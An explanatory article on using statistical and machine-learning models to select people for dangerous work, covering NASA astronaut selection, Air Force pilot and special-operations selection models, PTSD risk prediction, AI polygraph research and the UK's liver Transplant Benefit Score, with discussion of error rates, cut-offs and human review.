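# Selecting people for dangerous missions by algorithm: consent, appeal and responsibility

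## What it means to select people for danger by algorithm

Selecting people for danger by algorithm means using a statistical model, a scored test or an automated registry to help decide who will do work that may injure or kill them. Armed forces, space agencies and medical researchers have long had to make such choices, and for most of their history officers, doctors and boards made them by reading files and interviewing people. Software now does part of this work. A registry can identify the people who are liable for military service, and an online test can determine which astronaut applicants go on to the next test. Hospitals are also relevant, although they don't send patients into danger, because the algorithms they use to rank patients for organs and emergency care are the best-documented ones that rank people for survival.

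A high-risk mission is a task to which an organisation sends people knowing that no precaution will remove a real possibility of death or serious injury. Examples include spaceflights, combat tours and trials in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. No particular probability of death separates these missions from other dangerous work, such as roofing or fishing, but typically somebody selects the person for the danger, and help may not reach them once they are in it. Choosing whom to attack in war is a different question, because the person chosen is an adversary whose consent nobody seeks.

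### Screening, selection and assignment

People use the word "selection" for at least three decisions. Screening removes the unfit. Selection, in the strict sense, chooses among the fit. Assignment sends a particular person on a particular mission. The first two definitions roughly follow *Astronaut Selection* (2026), a review of how agencies and companies decide who may fly in space. According to the review, commercial operators mostly screen, because they have paying customers and want to find a way to accept them, perhaps by giving them a seat nearer the exit. Government agencies also screen, but they then select, and they turn away most applicants.

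The difference matters for software because screening has a standard to check against, such as an eyesight requirement, while selection has nothing so firm. According to The Space Review, an astronaut named Cassidy said the hardest step in choosing NASA's 2017 class was the final cut from 50 people to 12. It was harder than the cut from thousands of applicants to 120, he said, because every one of the 50 was "amazingly qualified and would be fantastic astronauts". At that point the board wanted the right mix of skills, which is a property of the group and not of anybody in it.

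Assignment to a mission can come years after selection. In the application form for its most recent class, *Astronaut Candidate* (2024), NASA asked people whether they would join without knowing how long they would wait for a mission, or whether they would get one. Candidates first train for two years, and according to the Associated Press' *Want to fly to the moon?* (2026), several more years can pass before they fly. In a conscript army, the time between selection and assignment may be only weeks.

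### The chain from data to responsibility

Most selections of this kind begin with data such as service records, test results and medical measurements. A *selection model* is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses such data to make a prediction for choosing among people. The number or category the model gives a person is that person's *score*. A program that only checks whether an applicant has a master's degree is not a selection model, because it applies a rule somebody wrote rather than making a prediction.

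Someone also has to decide how to use the scores. The *cut-off* is the score at which an organisation passes people on, rejects them or calls them up. The *ranking rule* uses the scores to put people in order, and so determines who counts as a better choice. Two hospitals with identical predictions about the same patients could still rank them differently if one puts first the patient most likely to survive and the other puts first the patient who will die soonest without treatment, and better prediction won't resolve that disagreement.

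Selection also involves the person's own say. A volunteer gives *informed consent*, which is free agreement by a competent person who understands the risks, the unknowns and the alternatives. A conscript is compelled to serve. People have their say at different stages. NASA applicants answer a question on a form about their willingness to work in dangerous situations before anyone has tested them, whereas a conscript may not be able to object until the call-up arrives.

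*Meaningful human review* is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence points against it, can lead reviewers to sign off on decisions without properly examining them. The timing of an appeal also matters a lot. A *suspensive appeal* stops a decision from taking effect until someone has heard the appeal. If the person selected dies, there may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no one seems to have had the knowledge and control needed for fair blame.

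### How NASA chose its 2025 class

In September 2025 NASA (2025) introduced ten astronaut candidates chosen from more than 8,000 applicants. A further round closed on 3 December 2026, and NASA expects to choose from it in late 2027. The announcement for the 2025 class on USAJOBS, the US government's hiring site, described the early stages of selection. Applicants sent a résumé and transcripts and answered an online questionnaire, which NASA used to judge whether they met the minimum qualifications. Their answers to an initial online assessment determined whether they had to take more online tests, for which the announcement told them to allow two and a half hours. Subject experts rated the written applications, giving priority to operational experience.

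The in-person rounds took place in spring 2025. KBR's *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process* (2025), a contractor's newsletter article, describes groups of 12 arriving every Monday and Thursday for five weeks, or about 120 people. Staff took blood, tested hearing, measured bone density and ran psychological tests, and set aside a day for psychological and psychiatric interviews. About half of those interviewed normally return for a second round, according to NASA's *Become An Astronaut*. In 2025 that round included heart monitoring during physical tests, exercises in mock-ups of the space station, and exhausting group workouts, which astronauts from the selection board watched. Psychologists then summarized the results for the board.

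People make the final choice of astronauts, as the law requires. Under a regulation that NASA (1989) issued and last amended in 2003, a panel of experts rates applicants as "Qualified" or "Highly Qualified", and a selection board ranks those rated "Highly Qualified". The board's final ranking combines its earlier evaluations with the interviews and takes account of veterans' preference. The board then recommends names to the director of the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and NASA's management approves them. The chief astronaut, currently Scott Tingle, chairs the board.

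It is unclear how much of astronaut selection is automated. In FedScoop's *NASA and OPM take steps to modernize astronaut applications*, J. Patrick Sharpe of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, called the 2024 application process fully automated and pointed to a new online "pre-screen assessment". In the 2020 round, his agency had helped NASA with a manual review. Sharpe said the change let the Astronaut Office concentrate on the best candidates. NASA did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

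"Fully automated" cannot cover everything, since experts still rated the written applications. The likeliest reading is that software took in the applications, moved them along and scored an early test, and that people did the rest. Neither Sharpe's comments nor the announcement explains how the test produced a result, where the cut-off lay, or whether a selection model was involved at all as opposed to an ordinary marked exam. It is also unclear whether a poor result could end an application before the expert panel saw it. The regulation sends everyone who meets the basic requirements to that panel. (Applicants, for their part, had to certify that they had used no generative AI.)

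A purpose-built AI tool for astronaut selection has reached the development stage, but perhaps no further. In July 2022 New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) signed an agreement with Axiom Space, a US company that flies private missions to the International Space Station. MBIE's *NZ researchers partnering with international space company* (2022) lists the support for each project as $90,000. One of the projects was the selection tool, led by Brian Russell of the New Zealand company Ambient Cognition. MBIE's *Artificial intelligence to support astronaut selection* (2023) describes a tool that would interact with applicants, or with serving astronauts due for recertification, flag medical conditions outside accepted standards, and identify who needs more tests or treatment. The partners planned laboratory and field trials. As of December 2026, there appears to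 be no public report of a trial or of the tool's use on a real applicant.

MBIE describes a screening tool, although its title refers to selection. The tool would alert a doctor if an applicant's heart needed another look. Nothing in the description suggests that it would rank healthy applicants against each other, which is the task Cassidy found so hard.

### False selection and false rejection

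A *false selection* is the choice of a person who is unfit for the mission or should have been exempt. A *false rejection* turns away a person who would have succeeded. Boards, doctors and models all make both errors. However accurate the method, a stricter cut-off reduces false selections but increases false rejections.

How strict a selection rule should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a candidate has probability *p* of being unfit, a false selection does harm *S* and a false rejection does harm *R*. The expected harm is *pS* if the candidate is chosen and (1 − *p*)*R* if they are turned away, so choosing them does less expected harm only when *p* is below *R*/(*R* + *S*). If a false selection is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 1 in 100. An organisation that follows this rule will turn away candidates who each have a 2 per cent chance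 of being unfit, although 98 in every 100 of them would have done well. *Astronaut Selection* reports a similar practice at government agencies, which reject most healthy and capable applicants to avoid rare failures with very large consequences. The formula assumes that both harms can be measured on one scale. When one of them is a death, weighing it against the other is a moral judgement that someone has to make before using the formula.

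*S* is so big in large part because wrongly sending someone can be irreversible. An applicant whom NASA unfairly rejects can apply again, and KBR notes that many do. The regulation lets qualified applicants update their old applications for later rounds, but under the 2024 announcement all previous applicants had to start again, and only those who reached an interview were promised feedback. Someone rejected at the online stage had to wait until November 2026 to try again, possibly without knowing why they had failed. But a person wrongly sent may die, and an inquiry that later finds the error can't help them, so checks for false selection have to come before the point of no return.

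For astronauts, that point is launch, not selection. NASA takes candidates on for 30 months and evaluates them throughout training, so a mistake the board made in 2025 can still be discovered in a swimming pool or a training jet, where the candidate will probably lose the job but survive. A conscript sent to the front within weeks has much less of this protection.

Both errors are hard to count afterwards. A fit astronaut can die because the spacecraft fails, and an unfit one may come home safely, so deaths are not a reliable measure of false selections. False rejections are even harder to count, because outcomes are known only for the people who were chosen, a problem that statisticians call *selective labels*. A false rejection can also happen without any misjudgement. If Cassidy was right about his 50 finalists, 38 of them were false rejections because there were only 12 places.

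In medicine, not being selected can be the more dangerous outcome. A patient whom a ranking rule places too low on a transplant list may die before being considered again.

### When a decision has been ceded

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding 2021 text for member states, contains the principle most relevant to selecting people for danger by algorithm: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." It does not define "ceded", but it calls for "final human determination" where a decision may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. It allows that people may sometimes hand over control in limited contexts, but says an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility.

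A program that picked a crew and ordered it to launch would plainly break the rule. A model that only shortens the list is a harder case. Read literally, the rule allows it, since a board still picks the ten, but the board's determination is final only for the people who reach it. More than 98 per cent of NASA's 8,000 applicants never reached the in-person tests, so whoever or whatever made the earlier cuts made the final decision about them.

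Whether that cedes a decision about life and death depends on whether the danger falls on the people selected or the people left out. Leaving a volunteer off an astronaut shortlist does not endanger them, and the board can still refuse an unfit person whom the software let through. With a call-up list, the danger falls on those the software selects, so the review has to include them. With a transplant list, it may fall on those left out, whom a reviewer looking only at the top names will not see. Using the same software could therefore comply with UNESCO's principle in one setting and violate it in another.

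The length of the list also affects how much choosing is left to the board. To fill ten places, a board must turn down 110 people if it receives 120 names, but only one if it receives eleven.

People who choose the test and set the cut-off can argue, with some justification, that they have ceded none of the decision. In 1959 NASA found its first astronauts by asking the military services for a list of personnel who met specific qualifications, and it would be odd to say that NASA had ceded the decision by doing so. But anyone could read those qualifications and dispute them. With a learned model, the person who sets the cut-off may not know which records produced a given score, and has not considered the individual at all.

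NASA already uses AI to inform a decision in which lives are more directly at stake than in any hiring test. FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* reports that an internal tool called Holy Grail draws on ten domains of data to help prepare recommendations on whether a mission is ready to fly safely. The agency used it for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the moon in April 2026. The tool did not choose the crew, and a recommendation is not a launch order. But an official who receives a recommendation keeps the decision, in UNESCO's sense, only if he or she could have found reasons in those ten domains to say "no-go" when the tool's output pointed to "go".

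## How the models score candidates and how well they predict

To overrule a score for good reasons, an official needs to know what it measures and how often it is wrong. Much of the published evidence comes from the US armed forces, especially from pilot training, where each failure is expensive and the records go back years. Nearly all of it is about predicting who will pass a course or satisfy a selection board, with very little on who will perform well, or survive, on a mission.

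### Building a selection model

For the master's thesis *Predicting Pilot Success Using Machine Learning* (2020), Giddings, an Air Force captain, began with 27,894 records of past trainees, with 232 columns of test results, flying hours, personality scores and training grades. Many of the columns were nearly empty. When he deleted every record with a gap, he kept 9,995 of the 25,832 records of people who had completed training, but only 55 of the 2,062 records of people who had failed. This removed almost all the failures from which a model could have learned, and every technique he tried then predicted that everybody would pass. He had to start again and fill the gaps with values from similar records.

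Someone also has to choose which outcome to predict. Giddings tried two, completing the course and finishing in the top tenth of the class, and the second was much harder to predict. His best technique identified about 12 per cent of the eventual top finishers from what the Air Force knew before training, and about 87 per cent from scores earned during training. But a class ranking consists largely of such scores, and they come too late to help decide whom to admit.

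Training a model means finding the settings that best fit the known outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest techniques, a computer gives each input a weight, adds everything up to get a total *y*, and converts the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*y*)). For completing the course, Giddings obtained

*y* = 1.389 + 0.0014 × flying hours + 0.0442 × age − 0.234 × dominance score,

where the dominance score comes from a personality test. A 24-year-old who has never flown and has a dominance score of zero gets a *y* of 2.45, which is a 92 per cent chance of passing. Three hundred hours of flying raise that to about 95 per cent. With a cut-off at 50 per cent practically nobody falls below the line, and this model did in fact predict that every candidate would pass.

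The test has to use candidates whose records were not used in training, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training data and then predict badly for everyone else (this is called overfitting). Giddings trained his models on a third of the records and tested them on the rest. But the records came from only about 12,000 people, many of whom had several. If he split the data by record and not by person, some of the test records came from people who were also in the training data, and the test would overstate how well the models predict for new candidates.

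Finally, people set the cut-off score, sometimes adding a stricter one to the legal minimum. *Strengthening U.S. Air Force Human Capital Management* (National Academies, 2021) reports that US law bars applicants without a high school diploma from enlisting if they score below the 31st percentile on the military's entrance test. The Air Force required the same people to reach the 65th. Evidence doesn't always change a cut-off. When an outside contractor recommended lower qualifying scores for certain Air Force careers, those career fields resisted.

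### Accuracy when almost everyone passes

The best-known figure for pilot selection comes from *Predicting success in United States Air Force pilot training* (Jenkins, Caballero and Hill, 2021), which compared several machine-learning techniques on historical training data. The best method, extremely randomized trees, predicted who would complete training with nearly 94 per cent accuracy. It combines the predictions of many decision trees whose branching points are partly random. The most important inputs were the type of degree a candidate held and the candidate's route to becoming an officer.

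Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, and it makes any model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. In Giddings's records, 92.6 per cent of trainees passed, so a rule that always predicts a pass is right 92.6 per cent of the time. Jenkins and colleagues may have used different records, but if failures were about as rare in theirs, the winning model was little more than one percentage point more accurate than that rule. The researchers knew about the imbalance and wanted a technique that could cope with it, so their model may have told failures from successes better than its accuracy shows. They also meant it to support the people who choose pilots, not replace them.

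King (2023), in *Predicting Success of Pilot Training Candidates Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, reported a different measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. Her best model scored 0.93, against 0.84 and 0.77 for the other two. But the rule that passes everyone would score 0.96 on Giddings's records, if passing counts as the outcome to predict. Both measures are hard to interpret without the pass rate in the data.

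King's more useful finding may be that the strongest predictor was a score the Air Force already had, the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM). The PCSM draws on aptitude tests and flying experience, dates back to at least the early 1990s, and is in everyday use. Its predictions are fairly modest. In a 1992 study that Giddings cites, the Air Force's written aptitude test had a correlation of 0.31 with passing pilot training, so it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in who passed. Adding flying experience and the other tests improved the prediction only a little.

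Models predict better once training has begun. Prasad-Rao, Pinon Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Attrition Risk and Aircraft Suitability Prediction in U.S. Navy Pilot Training*, used student aviators' flight grades to predict who would drop out. Their best model wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the students who finished. It identified 33 of the 66 who failed at flying but only 7 of the 23 who left at their own request, perhaps because flight grades are less affected by a decision to quit. These figures are more informative than an accuracy rate because they show each type of error separately.

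### The "responsible" pilot-selection system

In 2024 Air Force researchers proposed the Air Force Pilot Applicant Selection System, a full decision-support system for pilot selection boards. *Responsible Machine Learning for United States Air Force Pilot Candidate Selection* describes how they built it from data for 2010 to 2018. They predicted a merit score that trainees earn during the course. Merit scores differ even among trainees who pass, so using them avoids some of the difficulty caused by a pass rate above 90 per cent.

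The researchers wanted models that a board could question. Some were interpretable in themselves, such as a Gaussian Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, with a simple equation for each link. Others were black boxes, to which the researchers added two kinds of explanation. SHAP values divide a prediction among its inputs, so a board can see how much a candidate's flying hours, for example, raised or lowered the score. Conformal prediction puts a range around the score. It measures the model's errors on past candidates who were not in its training data, then sets a range wide enough to have contained the true result for, say, 90 per cent of them. If two candidates' ranges overlap almost completely, the board has good reason not to treat the higher score as evidence of a better candidate. The ranges are this reliable only if the new candidates resemble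 the past ones.

The researchers also aimed for "equitable" models, a goal that is harder to define. Giddings cites an earlier study in which women and members of minorities were more likely to leave pilot training. A model trained on such records can score members of those groups lower even if its inputs exclude sex and race, because other inputs, such as the route to becoming an officer, may correlate with them. Designers could require that a given score mean the same chance of success in every group, or that capable people in every group face the same risk of false rejection. When groups succeed at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't meet both requirements, so someone has to decide which matters more. An explanation of each score helps people find differences between groups, but doesn't show whether they reflect the candidates, the instructors or the course.

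Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*. They noted that the Pentagon was supporting the development of machine learning to help with personnel decisions, but that such tools had sometimes perpetuated or worsened inequities elsewhere.

### A thousand applicants

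Nearly everyone who starts pilot training finishes, which is unusual. Few people are suited to an elite unit or an astronaut class, so a model that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the people it recommends.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would succeed. A selection model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those who would succeed and 80 per cent of those who would fail. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 who would succeed, along with 180 of the 900 who would fail. About 31 per cent of the 260 people it flags would succeed. The model is 80 per cent accurate overall, while a rule that rejects everybody would be 90 per cent accurate.

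In general, if a share *b* of applicants would succeed, and the model is right about a share *s* of them and a share *t* of the rest, the proportion of flagged people who would succeed is

*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)).

With *s* and *t* both at 0.8, the proportion is 31 per cent when one applicant in ten is suitable, 80 per cent when half are, and 98 per cent when 93 in 100 are. The differences come from the share of suitable applicants, since the model is equally good in all three cases.

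Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, positioned so that the middle row matches the example.

| Cut-off | People flagged | Would succeed | False selections | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 531 | 95 (18%) | 436 | 5 |
| As in the example | 260 | 80 (31%) | 180 | 20 |
| Strict | 129 | 60 (47%) | 69 | 40 |
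| Very strict | 42 | 30 (71%) | 12 | 70 |

The best row depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they face another week of tests, the loose cut-off is sensible, because the tests can remove unsuitable people and the model has rejected only five good candidates. If they go straight into danger, even the very strict cut-off sends 12 people who should not have gone. None of the four cut-offs comes near the threshold of 1 in 100 that follows from treating a false selection as 99 times worse than a false rejection. The organisation needs better information about each candidate to reach that threshold, and moving the cut-off doesn't provide it.

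### Predicting what a special operations board will decide

In selection for an elite unit, the closest real case to this example, the models did moderately well. Deverill, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility of Machine Learning Applied to Military Assessment and Selection*, analysed 11,885 candidate records from five years of a unit's eight-week assessment course, with 89 features covering administrative facts, performance and psychology. *The Utility of Data Science Applied to Military Assessment and Selection*, Deverill's 2022 thesis on the same data, reports that the best of ten types of model was 77 per cent accurate. It was right 86 per cent of the time when it predicted that the unit would not select someone, but only 68 per cent of the time when it predicted selection. Performance features predicted best and psychological ones worst.

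Those three percentages together imply that the unit selected roughly 40 per cent of candidates, so always predicting "not selected" would have been right about 60 per cent of the time. By that standard, 77 per cent is probably a larger achievement than 94 per cent was in pilot training. Deverill concluded only that the model could help identify people unlikely to be chosen, and that the unit still needed the course to observe qualities such as leadership and resilience.

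Another figure of 94 per cent comes from Air Force Special Operations Command. Each year a board of about 15 senior officers there reads hundreds of personnel files, scores each from 6 to 10, and uses the average scores to list candidates to command squadrons. In a 2023 article, *Deep Neural Networks*, Newton and Masaitis trained a network to reproduce those scores from a personnel database. They had data on 332 officers and kept 83 aside for testing. The board had listed 43 of the 83. The network picked 38 of those 43 and nobody else, so it agreed with the board on 78 of the 83 officers, or 94 per cent.

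That is far better than guessing, since the board had selected about half. But with only 83 officers in the test, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 97 per cent. The network was also very large for its data. It had 75 inputs, two layers of 53 artificial neurons and nearly 7,000 adjustable weights, but was trained on only 249 people. Newton and Masaitis stopped the training early to prevent overfitting. They also repeated the exercise more than 100 times and got similar errors in all but one run, which is somewhat reassuring. They found no significant difference in scores by sex, race or ethnicity, but acknowledge that they had too few women (13) and Hispanic or Latino officers (eight) to settle the matter.

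The bigger limitation is that the network predicted what 15 officers would think of a file, so its accuracy is not independent evidence that the board picks good commanders. If those officers overrated graduates of the Air Force Academy, the network would learn to overrate them too, and its accuracy would go up. The model did give Academy graduates slightly higher scores on average. Newton and Masaitis wanted it to do the first sorting so that the board could spend its time discussing people near the cut-off, which is a reasonable use for a model that imitates the board.

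The Marine Raider experiment of 2019 had a more ambitious aim. Seck (2019) reported in *SOCOM Is Using AI to Search for the Ideal MARSOC Raider* that US Special Operations Command had begun collecting data on candidates for the Raiders, the Marines' special operations force, and meant to track them through selection and beyond. David Spirk, the command's chief data officer, wanted as much data as privacy rules allowed so that the machine could find patterns nobody had thought of, such as, in his invented example, every Raider coming from Arkansas. He expected a basic working product in about six months and said that the Army's special operations command was doing similar testing.

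Seck's article dates from the start of the experiment, so it describes what the command hoped for but can't show whether the tool worked. Spirk's example also illustrates a danger in the method, because anyone who searches enough columns of data on a few hundred people will almost certainly find a pattern like the Arkansas one, and it may only reflect where recruiters happened to go.

### From the course to the mission

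Course completion is an attractive outcome to predict because everyone who starts gets a clear result within months. Predicting it is also useful, since an army that loses fewer trainees saves money, and a pilot who can't land safely on a training flight should not go to war. But people sometimes treat the score as a measure of general worth. Air Force officials told the National Academies' committee that colleagues were using entrance-test scores to compare people later in their careers, although the test was designed only to predict who could complete initial technical training.

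*Influence of Personnel Factors on Air Force Fighter Mishaps via Bayesian Regression* (Cho, Chesney and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the outcome that matters by comparing nearly 15 years of accident records with the attributes of fighter pilots. Pilot communities that had flown ten more hours in the past year had, on average, a 5 per cent lower rate of serious mishaps. Communities with more instructors, more distinguished graduates and more pilots with graduate degrees also had slightly fewer serious mishaps.

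These results describe the pilots of a whole aircraft type, so a board can't use them to predict which of two applicants will crash. A fleet with more instructors may also have newer aircraft or easier missions. If the figure for flying hours does reflect cause and effect, it supports changing how much pilots fly rather than how they are selected, because an air force sets their flying hours after choosing them.

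Since the US Army's recruiting command took over initial training in late 2025, it has been able to track people from enlistment into their units and see who drops out and why, according to Military Times' *Army meets Reserve, Special Forces recruiting goals for first time* (2026). It learned early on that some trainee parachute riggers lacked the upper-body strength for the job. The Army next intends to use AI to match jobs to recruits' interests, aptitudes and qualifications, according to UA.News' *US Army revamps recruiting for priority military specialties*, a summary of Seck's December 2026 article *US Army revamps recruiting to focus on 'precision' screening for high-need jobs*. For now, the AI that the command has described in use does not choose people. It is a chatbot that answers questions for about 12,000 users, according to Lacdan (2026), in *Army exceeds recruiting projections,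 revamps approach, harnesses AI*.

### The people missing from the data

Almost all of these studies have outcomes only for people who were selected, a problem called selective labels. Giddings had records only of people the Air Force had accepted for training, so his models could not learn how rejected applicants would have flown. He suggested that including all applications might help, but that would add the rejected applicants' test scores without showing how they would have performed in training.

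The gap can bias a model as well as limit it. Suppose a board admits people with low test scores only when they impress it in an interview, and those few do well. If the records include the test scores but not the interviews, low scores will appear to do no harm, and a model trained on those records may recommend low scorers whom the board would have rejected.

Restricted range is a related problem. When an organisation admits only people with high scores, their scores differ little, and the test seems to predict performance less well than it does. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the organisation takes the top fifth. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.26. Someone who looked only at the trainees might conclude that the test was nearly worthless and drop it, and the organisation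 would then admit weaker candidates. The correlation of 0.31 for the Air Force's aptitude test probably understates its value for the same reason.

An organisation could check whether it wrongly turns people away by admitting a few at random from below the cut-off and seeing how they do. That may be acceptable in a classroom, or in a training aircraft with an instructor on board, but it is much harder to defend when failure can kill the person or the rest of the team. An organisation can therefore safely learn less about its wrongful rejections as the work becomes more dangerous.

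Small groups make it harder to build and test a model. According to the National Academies, 35 people entered the pipeline for the Air Force's special operations weather teams in 2017. The selection course removed 82 per cent and the qualification course 67 per cent of the rest, which would leave about two people. NASA's 2025 astronaut class has only ten members. Even if all ten do well, the selection process could still be one that picks an unsuitable person up to 26 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A model with dozens of inputs cannot learn from so few people who makes a good astronaut. Combining classes gives more people, but it mixes those chosen to fly the space shuttle with those chosen to live on a space station or go to the moon.

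That mixture is an example of a shift between past and future missions, which can make a model that once worked unreliable. Newton and Masaitis found a similar problem within a single year's data. Special tactics officers, who lead ground teams and have differently timed careers, increased the network's errors so much that Newton and Masaitis excluded them. The 2024 pilot-selection system was built from data on people who trained between 2010 and 2018, and the Air Force has since experimented with teaching pilots in virtual reality. For newer jobs, such as flying small drones in combat, there may be hardly any past data. Testing a model on unseen candidates from the same years won't reveal these problems, so the builder has to keep testing it on candidates from later years.

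### Should a predicted trauma keep a soldier at home?

Some models predict how a deployment will affect a person. Army STARRS, a large study of mental health in the US Army, questioned soldiers shortly before they left for Afghanistan and again after they returned. Researchers can use the earlier answers to train a model that predicts who will later have post-traumatic stress disorder. Testing it on a brigade left out of the model's training data is stricter than testing it on a random selection of soldiers, because soldiers in the same brigade share many experiences.

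Suppose that 150 of 1,000 soldiers would develop the disorder if they all deployed, and that the third with the highest predicted risk includes 62 per cent of those cases. If the model flags that third, 93 of the 333 flagged soldiers would develop the disorder and 240 would not. The other 57 cases would be among the 667 unflagged soldiers. The risk is therefore about 28 per cent in the flagged group and 9 per cent in the rest. If the army keeps a flagged soldier at home, it will normally send somebody else, who also has some risk. On these figures, replacing five flagged soldiers with unflagged ones would prevent about one case.

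A score of this quality seems too weak to keep a soldier at home on its own, because most of the people it flagged would have been fine and losing a deployment can damage a career. Still, preventing one case for every five swaps is a real benefit, and an army that knows about a risk and ignores it is hard to defend. The soldiers' answers also came from a research study. If soldiers knew that admitting to nightmares or a violent childhood could keep them from deploying, many would presumably stop admitting it, and those most at risk might become the hardest to find. Soldiers who wanted to stay at home would have a reason to report such problems falsely.

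The score is better used to decide whom to offer help. A false alarm then leads only to a conversation with a clinician, so a loose cut-off is reasonable, though it would be reckless for choosing a crew. The clinician may still conclude that a particular soldier should not go, based on evidence about that soldier that the two of them can discuss.

### The AI polygraph

All the models described so far predict something an organisation can eventually observe, even if only a board's decision. But critics of the Pentagon's work on AI lie detection doubt that the signals it uses measure lying at all. The Pentagon uses the polygraph when vetting people for security clearances, which many sensitive military jobs require. The traditional polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure, and a human examiner interprets the reactions.

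The Pentagon's budget request included $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026). The programme would combine AI scoring with contactless sensors. Congress had not approved the money when Qubit reported this in September.

Accounts conflict over what kind of AI the programme involves. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes declassified slides, obtained by reporters, that show research since 2019 on models that look for emotion and "deceptive speech". Developers trained an early version partly on text from Twitter and Reddit. One slide from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant while a camera and microphone feed several language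 models. In July 2026 a Pentagon official was still defending AI analysis as an aid to human investigators. After reporters asked about critics' objections, the agency in charge said that its active research included no generative AI, large language models, voice analysis or reading of facial expressions. It didn't say whether the research included other kinds of models that scan language for signs of deception.

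The scientific objection is that lying has no reliable outward sign. David Markowitz, who studies communication at Michigan State University, told Military Times that he had not yet seen evidence of cues that either a human or an AI could rely on. In research so far, AI analysis of speech, voices and faces has been about as accurate as a coin toss. A researcher named Meijer discussed a commercial system that adds eye measurements to heart rate with The Intercept (2023). He said technology has been able to measure emotion for decades, but a person may be upset because they are lying or because they are afraid that nobody will believe them. Better sensors would measure the emotion more precisely but would not show which of these caused it.

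Defenders of the research can point out that the existing polygraph is a low standard to beat. Greg Rinckey, a former Army lawyer who represents people in clearance cases, told Military Times that any more reliable test would be a step forward, though he asked how accurate the new one was. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), the JASON group, scientists who advise the US government, found that the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth well above chance when the questions concerned a specific incident. The group did not consider it useful for screening, where there is no incident to ask about. They also judged most of the newer methods unproven, including thermal imaging and eye tracking.

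The calculation for the thousand applicants also applies to polygraph screening, with worse results. The polygraph examiners' association claims 80 to 94 per cent accuracy. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* notes that 2.8 million people work for the Pentagon, so tens of thousands could face false accusations. If all 2.8 million took the test and nearly all were honest, a test that was 94 per cent accurate would still wrongly flag about 168,000 people.

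Machine learning can't easily repair this, because it needs past cases with known answers. Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University, told MIT Technology Review that nobody knows whether the verdicts in earlier polygraph tests were correct, as Qubit reports. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to agree with the examiners. The Pentagon's official said that its models learned mainly from volunteers in laboratory studies, where the researchers can know who is lying. But volunteers have little to lose by lying in an experiment, so a model that does very well in the laboratory could still mistake fear for guilt in an honest officer whose career depends on the result.

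## How a ranking rule allocates survival in transplant and triage

There may be no right answer to which of two dying patients should get a liver, whereas an applicant is either lying or not, even if no machine can tell. Doctors can predict how long each patient would live with and without a transplant, but someone still has to decide what makes one of them the better choice. The UK made that decision for a national waiting list in 2018, and researchers have since worked out in some detail how it affected particular patients.

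### The Transplant Benefit Score

Before 2018, a donated liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's part of the country, and the centre chose among its own patients, mainly by need. Doctors measured need with UKELD, a fairly simple score based on blood tests. A working group then compared several ranking rules for a national list. Under a need rule, the liver goes to the patient who would die soonest without it; under a utility rule, to the patient who would live longest with it; and under a benefit rule, to the patient for whom the transplant makes the biggest difference. The group recommended the benefit rule. The Liver Advisory Group of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the UK's transplant lists, approved it in principle in May 2015, after patient groups had a chance to comment.

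NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's expected survival over five years with a particular donor's liver, minus their expected survival over five years on the waiting list. In symbols,

*B*(5) = *A*(5) − *W*(5),

where *A*(5) is the number of years the patient can expect to live out of the next five with this liver, and *W*(5) is the number without it. Each is the area under a predicted survival curve, so a patient with an 80 per cent chance of being alive throughout the third year gets 0.8 of a year for it. The two predictions come from separate statistical models. The agency built the original waiting-list model from the records of 4,827 adults who joined the list between 2006 and 2012.

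The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, including the donor's age and blood group, and the patient's age, blood-test results and type of liver disease. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the order of patients can change from one liver to the next. For each liver, a computer ranks the patients of compatible blood group and weight from the highest score to the lowest. The patient at the top gets the offer, and if that patient's team declines, it goes to the next patient.

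The score does not decide every allocation. People with sudden liver failure come first. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to individual centres, which choose the recipient. Another group has "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can severely reduce quality of life but are not likely to be fatal soon. The five-year calculation would undervalue a transplant for them, so the computer randomly assigns 10 per cent of the livers that reach this stage to their list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, of which 2,389, a little over a third, went to patients the score had selected by name.

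### One pair of patients under four rules

In this invented example, a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old are both waiting when a liver becomes available. Over the next five years, the 30-year-old can expect to live 4.6 years with the transplant and 3.5 without it, and the 62-year-old 4.1 with it and 1.9 without. Over the next 25 years, the 30-year-old can expect to live 22 years with the transplant and 8 without it, and the 62-year-old 11 with it and 3 without.

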